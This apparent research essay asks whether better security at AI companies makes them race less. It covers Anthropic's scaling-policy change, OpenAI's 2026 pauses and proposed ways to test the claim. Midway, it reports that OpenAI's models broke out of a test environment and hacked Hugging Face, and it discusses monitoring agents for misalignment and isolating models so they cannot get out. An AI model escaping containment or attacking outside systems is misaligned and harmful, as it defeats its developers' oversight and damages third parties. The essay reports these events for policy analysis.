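Anthropic changed its main safety policy in the same month. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

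The timing is weak evidence that the policy change is linked to the distillation accusations, since a company rarely rewrites such a policy in a few weeks. The policy's content matters more. The claim that better security reduces racing depends on leaders being more careful when their lead is longer, and Anthropic's policy includes a version of that idea. If distillation shortens Anthropic's lead as much as the company fears, it also makes a pause less likely under that policy. This is an inference from two of Anthropic's positions, and it doesn't depend on the timing.

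The rule supports only part of the claim. It makes a significant lead a condition for pausing, but a company can meet that condition and still carry on. It also applies whether the lead was lost to theft or to a rival's own work. Suppose six months counts as significant. If the closest rival is three months behind through its own work, Anthropic would not pause even with perfect security. If the rival is nine months behind but could steal enough to get within three, better security could preserve the lead needed for a pause. Security therefore affects whether a company can pause under this rule only when rivals are far behind and depend on copying to catch up, and the close competition between AI companies suggests that this is uncommon.

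The change also has a less flattering possible explanation. Pausing is expensive, and a company that wanted to avoid it could promise to pause only under a condition it expected to meet rarely. Anthropic therefore has an interest in believing that its lead is too small to require a pause. To show that the rule describes its real motives, it would have to gain a clear lead, face a danger it was not ready for, and then pause.

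The policy is still better evidence about AI companies than the laboratory games or the nuclear race. Anthropic has rivals and investors, and it chose to tell them that its caution depends on its position in the race. But the policy is a statement of intent, and we cannot yet compare it with Anthropic's behaviour.

### When security itself stops the work

Security measures can slow a company without making anyone feel safer. In August 2026 OpenAI paused any work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, that did not meet new security requirements. The stricter controls included isolated testing environments and more monitoring, according to an article republished by the office of US Rep. Lieu. OpenAI said it was monitoring Astra for "risky actions and misalignment" whenever the model carried out tasks on its own as an agent, including during training.

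This pause is the strongest example of security slowing an AI company, because the stated reason for it was the security requirement. It does not support the claim that better security makes companies race less, because OpenAI stopped the work until it met the requirements, not because it felt its lead was safe.

The controls also had purposes other than preventing theft. Monitoring a model for misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended) protects other people from the model. An isolated environment can make it harder both for an intruder to get in and for the model to get out. We therefore can't assume that a company that adds such controls has become more worried about theft, or that it will be more confident afterwards about keeping its secrets.

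In its other pause that month, OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks after its own models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI announced new security protocols at the same time. Other pauses in 2026, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, also followed incidents with the companies' own agents.

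None of these pauses tests the security claim, because nobody had stolen anything from the companies that paused. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reason to stop whether or not its own secrets were safe, since it needed to find out what had gone wrong and prevent it from happening again. It also faced political pressure from members of Congress, who had introduced a bill after the attack that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models.

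OpenAI improved its security and slowed some of its training in the same month, which is what we would expect if better security made companies race less. But the incident caused both changes. A researcher who looked only at dates could wrongly conclude that the new protocols caused the slowdown.

OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks despite having close rivals, so competition does not make every delay impossible. In the role-play exercises, however, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns. OpenAI paused training, which may be easier to postpone than deployment of a finished system, and it did so after a real attack on another company. Two weeks is also much less than the months of extra care that a secure lead is supposed to allow.

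### Racing can also weaken security

Racing could also be a cause of weak security. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that companies spend too little on security partly because it would slow them down. He writes in *Why Security Comes First* that a company that acted alone would give its competitors an advantage, and that much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of the world. A company with lax security might never learn of a theft, and if it did, the public might not, so it would face few consequences for its carelessness.

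If he is right, the companies that race hardest will tend to have the weakest security. An outsider who saw the two together could conclude that fear of theft causes racing, when racing had caused the weak security. His argument is also a reason to think that companies do not fear theft very much, since a company that expected a theft to destroy its lead would have a strong selfish reason to prevent it, even if outsiders never found out.

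Brundage argues from incentives and gives no data on what companies spend. He cites experts who drew on interviews with staff at leading AI companies and thought those companies were years from being able to keep out well-resourced states. This is evidence that security is weak, but not that incentives are the cause, because keeping such states out may simply be very hard. The Fireworks breaches fit part of his account. At least one customer, the workspace company Notion, punished Fireworks by disconnecting its systems. But Fireworks had exposed its customers' data and had to tell them, while a developer that loses only its own algorithms may have no customers to warn.

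In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how to change these incentives. They compared seven American systems of security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. The bodies that set up those systems believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. The RAND researchers have similar doubts about AI companies' voluntary commitments, partly because of competitive pressure.

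This is better evidence than argument alone because it draws on industries that have tried such rules. But the case studies cover how to get firms to follow security standards. They do not measure whether AI companies neglect security because of a race, or whether firms in any industry became more careful once they felt secure.

Brundage wants AI companies to improve security together, so that none loses by going first. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to encourage this, from mandatory government standards to voluntary cooperation, and rate mandatory standards as the most secure and the most burdensome. If every leading company had to meet the same standard, they would all slow down right away, and their leads over one another might hardly change. They would also find it harder to copy each other, which would make winning the race more valuable and might speed it up later.

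The statement in *AI Security Priorities* that stolen weights could make races worse is informed opinion. More than 20 experts and industry leaders contributed through interviews and a workshop that decided which security problems were most important. Subject experts then wrote the individual sections from their own knowledge and research. Ranking problems does not test how companies react to a theft. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

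### What strict security costs safety research

Some AI safety researchers expect strict security to slow their own work, perhaps more than it slows work on making models more capable. Much safety research consists of giving the most advanced model unusual tasks, training it in different ways and looking for failures. That requires many people to have broad access to the model, which makes it easier to steal.

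Under tighter security, small obstacles would add up for researchers. They would wait for permission to run an experiment or use a new tool. They might not be able to take large amounts of data out of a secure system, because the data could reveal something about the weights. This would especially hinder people who study a model's internal workings. Researchers would also have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with, see fewer results from other teams and face limits on using the newest models as research assistants.

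OpenAI's experience with tenting gives this prediction some support. SiliconANGLE reports that the practice made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One insider told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that more people later got access to the particular things they needed. The burden seems to have eased as OpenAI adjusted its rules. The accounts do not separate safety teams from others, so it is unclear which kind of research suffered more.

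The difference matters because the security claim depends on extra time leading to extra care. Suppose better security extends a company's lead from six months to nine but slows its safety research by a third. If the company spends the whole lead on safety research, it does the same amount of work as before. It would have raced less, because it waited three months longer, but its system would be no safer.

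## How the claim could be tested

A company can race less without becoming any safer, so a test of the security claim needs separate results for pace and for precautions. In both cases, the quantity to estimate is the change that would follow if the company's fear of theft fell and nothing else changed. Suppose Y is the number of days a company tests a model before releasing it, and f is the chance its leaders give to a damaging theft in the coming year. The effect of a fall in fear from 50% to 10% is

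Y(f = 10%) − Y(f = 50%)

for the same company at the same time. Nobody can observe both values, because the leaders hold only one belief at a time. Researchers have to estimate the missing value from another company, an earlier date or people who received different information.

It is hard to change a company's fear without changing anything else, because new security measures usually also slow its work, keep rivals further behind and hide its progress. A government considering a security rule would want to know the combined effect of all these changes. The security claim concerns only the effect of reduced fear, so the two effects have to be measured separately.

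The effect may also differ between leaders and followers. If better security made a leader test for 20 more days and a follower for 20 fewer, the average effect would be zero. Researchers should therefore estimate the effect separately for each group.

### What to measure

The most direct way to measure fear is to ask staff in confidence. They would need to estimate both how likely a rival is to steal something useful in the next year and how much time the theft would save the rival. A 10% chance of losing a year's lead is an average loss of about five weeks, while a 50% chance of losing two weeks is an average loss of only one. Researchers have long asked scientists similar questions. Hill and Stein cite a 1974 survey in which nearly two thirds of scientists said a rival had beaten them to a result at least once, and a third were moderately to very concerned about it happening in their current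 work.

Some AI companies may already have a way to ask their employees about theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a plan by xAI to survey employees about future developments in AI. xAI could easily add such questions to the survey, although employees may be less frank with their employer than with outsiders.

An outside auditor's finding that a company has reached a given security level, such as SL3, is better evidence than the company's own word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside assessment of both safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Such audits would give researchers comparable data on both, but they might lead companies to improve both at once, which would make the effects harder to separate.

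| Quantity | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of theft | Confidential staff survey | The people who answer may not make the decisions |
| Fear of theft | Mentions of theft in published risk disclosures | Lawyers write them with lawsuits in mind, and private companies may publish none |
| Security | Level confirmed by an outside auditor | Strong defences do not always make leaders feel safe |
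| Pace | Time between releases | It includes time spent on testing |
| Pace | Research spending | It can rise while progress slows |
| Precautions | Days from finished model to release | Marketing plans, chip shortages and fear of distillation also cause delays |
| Precautions | Length of outside testing | A larger team can run the same tests in fewer days |
| Precautions | Share of staff who work on safety | Companies define safety work differently, and some may include security |

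The measures of pace and precautions can overlap. Suppose a company takes six months to develop each model and one month to test it, so it releases one every seven months. If it doubles the testing time, it releases one every eight months and seems to be racing less, although it develops models as fast as before. Researchers should therefore measure pace by how long the company takes to develop a model, and precautions by what it does between then and release. These stages can overlap, because a company can keep improving a model while testing it.

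Protein research was easier to study than AI releases are. Hill and Stein say a test of their model needs discrete and comparable projects, a measure of how close competing projects are, a forecast of each project's importance and an objective measure of quality. AI releases are discrete, but they differ greatly from one another, and there is no public archive of ratings for how carefully each company tested its models.

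### Comparing cases chosen by a stated rule

Barnard and Robertson suggested looking for firms that took fewer precautions because they feared hackers. That search would find only cases that fit the claim. Researchers should instead list thefts and near misses before they know what the victims did next, and keep every incident on the list even if it changed nothing. Barnard and Robertson link to a list of high-stakes breaches that stops in 2020, and to some later examples. Court files and the breach notices that companies send to customers would add more cases.

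The next step is to choose cases from the list. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, tested 11 rules for choosing two cases, using simulated data in which they knew the true effect. Their results support choosing pairs that differ as much as possible in the suspected cause and as little as possible in other influences. The estimates from the best rule were almost a hundred times closer to the true effect than those from the worst.

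A researcher could compare two drug companies of similar size, with similar products at the same stage of development, where only one had discovered an intruder. Drug trials have planned lengths and numbers of patients, so the researcher could see whether that company shortened its trials or enrolled fewer patients than planned. AI companies have no equally standard measure of care.

Plümper and colleagues found that even good rules are less reliable when the effect is weak, when the cause is closely correlated with other influences, or when the outcome is yes or no. So it is better to record how many days of testing a company dropped than whether it dropped any. Correlation with other influences is harder to deal with, because companies with weak security may also be careless in other ways.

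*A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* reports simulations in which different rules did well: random sampling, choosing cases that cover a wide range, and choosing cases with an unusually large influence on the overall estimate. Plümper and colleagues accept that random choice is right on average over many studies, but a single study of two random cases can be far from the truth. A researcher who can study only two cases should probably match them, while one who can study 20 could draw them at random from the list.

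There are few enough leading AI companies that researchers could study all of them, an option Seawright (2025) lists in *Case Selection*. Gisselquist, in *Paired comparison and theory development*, points out that advice on choosing cases usually assumes that researchers know the full set, which is a big assumption for many topics. It fails for thefts that victims hide or never notice. Researchers could partly address this by starting from a list of companies and asking each one confidentially about thefts, including those it never reported.

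This design could show whether victims' behaviour varies and which explanations are worth pursuing, but a handful of cases would be too few to show that theft caused any difference.

### Tracing a decision through company records

Process tracing tests a causal account of one case by looking for the evidence that each step should have left. For the security claim, the account begins with better security and ends with more precautions.

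| Step | Record to look for | Evidence against the step |
|---|---|---|
| Security improved | Audit reports and completed security projects | The new measures were announced but never installed |
| Leaders became less afraid of theft | Lower estimates in risk registers or board papers | Estimates stayed the same or rose |
| They expected to stay ahead for longer | A revised forecast of when rivals would catch up | The forecast did not change |
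| They allowed more time | A later release date, with the reasons for it | The delay came before the new security, or had another cause |
| Staff used the time for precautions | Test logs, staff assignments and repairs made before release | Staff spent the time on new features |

Some of these records can rule out an explanation but not confirm it. Methodologists call this a hoop test, because an explanation must get through the hoop to remain possible. Dates often provide this kind of test. If OpenAI shortened its safety tests before anyone there suspected DeepSeek of copying, that suspicion could not have been the cause. If it shortened them afterwards, the suspicion could have been the cause, but so could ordinary competition.

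Methodologists call evidence a smoking gun if it would strongly support an explanation, even though its absence proves little. An example would be a memo in which a chief executive approved another month of testing because nobody could now steal the model.

As a rough example, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that better security caused a particular delay. She would expect to find such a memo in 40% of cases where security caused the delay and in 2% of cases where it did not. Finding the memo would raise her estimate to 83%. Not finding it would lower her estimate only to 13%, because most companies would never write the reason down.

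The *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* recommends this kind of probabilistic reasoning and warns that more than one rival explanation can be true. A company may delay a release both because it feels safe from theft and because a regulator has asked questions, so proving that the regulator influenced the decision would not refute the claim that security did too.

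The main obstacle is getting access to companies' internal records. Lawsuits sometimes make these records public, but mostly the ones about who took what. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules require developers to explain, in a report on the model, why they went ahead with deployment. Such reports would help establish dates and official reasons, but a company is unlikely to tell a regulator that it rushed out a model because it feared theft. Researchers would need board papers and release schedules, probably under an agreement that lets the company check for secrets but not veto the findings.

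Even with full access to a company's records, one case would show only that fear of theft can affect a decision. A company that volunteers its records may also be unusually careful.

### Using breaches and new rules

Economists compared firms in different states before and after court rulings. To do the same with AI companies, researchers need an event that changed the fear of theft at some companies but not others. Discovering a break-in should raise that fear, and complying with a new security rule should lower it. A blocked attack would be especially useful because it could frighten a company without giving its rivals anything, so a shorter lead could not explain any change in behaviour.

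Researchers could also use a breach at a supplier to test the claim. After the break-ins at Fireworks AI, a few of its customers had more reason to worry about their unfinished models than similar companies that used other suppliers. If the choice of supplier had nothing to do with plans for safety testing, researchers could compare how release dates and safety tests changed in the two groups. But the other companies will have heard the news too and may also have become more afraid, which would make the estimated effect too small.

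The small number of leading AI companies itself makes the claim hard to test. Suppose three of six companies tighten their security, and researchers record how many days each of the six adds to its testing. The three that tightened security add 12, 9 and 4 days, and the other three add 3, 0 and −2 days. The averages differ by eight days.

A permutation test checks how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. If tighter security had no effect on any company, the six numbers would be the same whichever three companies had adopted it. There are 20 ways to pick three companies from six, and the researchers calculate the difference for each. The p-value is the share of these 20 differences that are at least as large as the real one. Here the real difference is the largest, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

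With six companies split this way, the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.05, however large the effect. A chance change at one company can also weaken the result. If the company that added three days had added six for some unrelated reason, another of the 20 groupings would show a larger difference than the real one, and the p-value would double to 0.10. A two-sided test, which allows for security either increasing or reducing care, could not give a p-value below 0.10.

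Hagemann's version of the test can first reach the usual 5% threshold with three affected and three unaffected groups, which allow 20 possible groupings (*Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, 2018). Six of each would allow 924, but there are not 12 leading AI companies similar enough to compare.

More familiar statistical methods can give false confidence. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data with no real effect and 100 unaffected units for comparison. A standard test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 22% of the time with three affected units and 84% with one. They advise researchers to state the extra assumptions that any method for so few units requires. A cautious researcher could run several reasonable methods and report the largest p-value.

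The permutation test assumes that any three of the six companies were equally likely to tighten security. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns against relying on such tests when the affected groups were not chosen at random or differ systematically from the others. Companies that tighten security may be larger, richer or under more government pressure, and any of these could also affect their testing.

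A low p-value would also be easy to misread. Alvarez and colleagues explain that this kind of test examines whether the event affected anyone at all. If security made leaders more careful and followers less careful, the test could detect an effect even if average care had not changed.

The method is much more promising in industries with hundreds of firms. For example, researchers could compare recalls and injuries before and after the trade-secret rulings. This would show how real firms behave, but researchers would still have to argue that AI companies behave similarly.

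### Asking AI staff to judge a release

A survey experiment can vary the risk of theft in a scenario while keeping everything else the same, as Hill and Stein did with the risk of competition.

A version for AI staff could describe a company that has finished a model and is six months ahead of its closest rival. Its safety team has found some worrying behaviour and wants more time. A trusted security review puts the chance of a rival stealing the model during the next three months at 5% in one version and 50% in the other. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, and then answers three questions:

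- How many weeks should the company wait before release?
- Which of the planned tests should it run?
- How much of its computing power should go to making the next model more capable?

The answers would show whether theft risk affects each of delay, care and racing. The scenario must also state how soon the rival could catch up through its own work. Otherwise participants told that the risk of theft is high might also assume that the rival is stronger, and researchers could not distinguish fear of theft from fear of preemption. Afterwards, participants should estimate both risks themselves, so that researchers can check whether they believed the scenario.

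The required sample is manageable. If answers to the question about waiting have a standard deviation of about six weeks, an experiment with around 140 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting a two-week difference at the 5% level. Recruiting the right people would be harder. Executives make the final decisions, but they are few and busy. Companies may also forbid staff to answer. Few people may reply, as with Hill and Stein's larger survey, and the AI staff who do may care more about safety than their colleagues do.

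People may also say they would wait when they would not. If everyone exaggerates their caution by the same amount, the difference between the two versions is still accurate. But that difference would be misleading if people were more willing to admit they would hurry when they could use a thief as an excuse.

### A laboratory race with theft

A laboratory game could show how people behave when they have something to lose, which the survey cannot. In the first stage, two players spend points to get ahead. In the second, the leader can finish at once or take up to five extra rounds of precautions, each of which lowers the chance of a disaster. During each extra round, the rival may steal the leader's progress, with a probability that both players know from the start. A disaster costs the leader the prize and also cancels a donation to charity, so that, as with AI, some of the harm falls on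 outsiders. Researchers would measure racing by the points spent in the first stage and precautions by the number of extra rounds.

Researchers would vary the risk of theft and whether players can see their rival's progress. The risk would be high in half of the games and low in the rest, and players would see their rival's progress in half of the games at each risk level. This would show whether protecting methods has a different effect from hiding progress, as habryka suspected. To measure the effect of fearing theft rather than of losing the lead, researchers should compare decisions that players make before any theft has happened, such as whether the leader takes the first extra round.

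According to Hill and Stein, Tiokhin and Derex tested a related idea in a 2019 laboratory experiment. They studied whether competition leads researchers to use smaller samples, which are quicker to collect but less reliable.

The number of players depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 50% of leaders choose the safe option when theft is likely, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% when it is unlikely. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual formula for the number of independent players in each group is

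n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact calculation gives 388, so about 390 players per group is a sensible target. Detecting a rise of only five points would take about four times as many players.

The formula assumes that players choose independently, which is wrong when they react to one another. For this reason, Pham and colleagues treat the whole race, rather than each decision, as the main independent unit. If both players in a pair make the choice and the correlation between their choices is 0.3, each group needs 30% more players, or about 510. If partners always make the same choice, each pair counts as one observation and each group needs 780 players. In the two-stage game, only the leader chooses whether to wait, so getting 390 choices per group would also take 780 players.

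A cheaper design would have each person play against the recorded moves of an earlier player, and would tell them this. The choices would then be independent, but players could no longer influence their rival, and that influence matters for the first stage.

The experiment can vary visibility as well as theft risk without needing more players. Four groups of 195 independent players, 780 in total, would provide 390 at each level of theft risk and 390 at each level of visibility. Detecting whether visibility changes the effect of theft risk by ten points would require about four times as many players, or roughly 3,100. At an assumed £5 per player, payments would cost about £3,900 for the smaller experiment and £15,600 for the larger one.

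The weakness of this test is that people playing a game for a few pounds may not behave like a company worth billions. Including some people who work at AI companies would show whether they play differently from the other players, but probably not how they behave at work.

### Joint changes, secrecy and watchful rivals

Real AI companies are hard to study mainly because they often improve security and safety together. A new chief executive, a frightening incident or a new law can lead to both. If every company that tightened security also expanded its safety team in the same month, no statistical adjustment could separate the effects of the two changes.

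Comparing a company's open and closed models might help show whether better security is the reason it tests for longer. A company that is about to publish a model's weights loses little if somebody steals them first. If it tests for longer because it is less afraid of theft, the change should therefore appear mainly in its closed models, whereas a general shift towards safety should lengthen testing for both kinds. But closed models are usually the most capable, so a new safety policy might also apply mainly to them. Few companies release enough models of both kinds for the comparison to be precise.

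Secrecy affects every measure that depends on company records. A regulator or auditor could collect the data and publish only industry-wide results, but there are so few companies that a reader might still guess which one was responsible for a result.

Surveys can protect individuals better by using a list experiment. Half of the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many are true. The other half see the same four and a sensitive one, such as "My company brought a release forward because it feared theft." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20% of the second group counted the sensitive statement as true, but nobody can tell who they were. The estimate is much less precise than one from a direct question, so the method needs a large sample.

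The last difficulty is that AI companies respond to one another. Suppose better security makes a leader feel safer, so it adds ten days of testing, and a follower responds by adding ten days too, without changing its own security. Comparing the two companies would show no effect, even though security had caused 20 days of extra testing. If the follower instead cut ten days to catch up, the comparison would show a gain of 20 days, even though total testing had not changed.

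Researchers could avoid this by comparing whole industries, but AI would then count as a single case. Races in laboratory experiments do not have this problem because no pair can see the others.

### Which tests to run first

This ranking weighs what each design could settle against its cost.

| Rank | Design | What it could settle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference-in-differences in industries with many firms | Whether real firms took more care when their secrets became safer | A year or more of work on existing records |
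| 2 | Survey experiment with AI staff | Whether theft risk alone changes the decisions they say they would make | Persuading about 300 suitable people to answer |
| 3 | Process tracing inside an AI company | Whether fear of theft changed a real decision there | Access to confidential records |
| 4 | Laboratory race | Whether safer leads make players more careful, and how much harder they compete for them | Several thousand pounds for the simpler version |
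| 5 | Comparative cases | Which explanations deserve closer study | Months of research on each set of cases |

The study of other industries comes first because it would measure what firms did, and court rulings have already created the comparison. The same method would come last if researchers applied it only to the leading AI companies, because six firms are too few for a convincing result. The survey ranks above process tracing mainly because it does not depend on a company opening its files. If a company did open them, process tracing would rank higher, since the records could show why the company made a real decision.

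The survey and the laboratory race are quick enough to run during the slower work. If neither AI staff nor players became more careful when the risk of theft fell from high to low, the security claim would be doubtful, because real companies also face costs and rivals that make it harder to slow down. If both groups became more careful, it would be worth spending more to find out whether companies do too.
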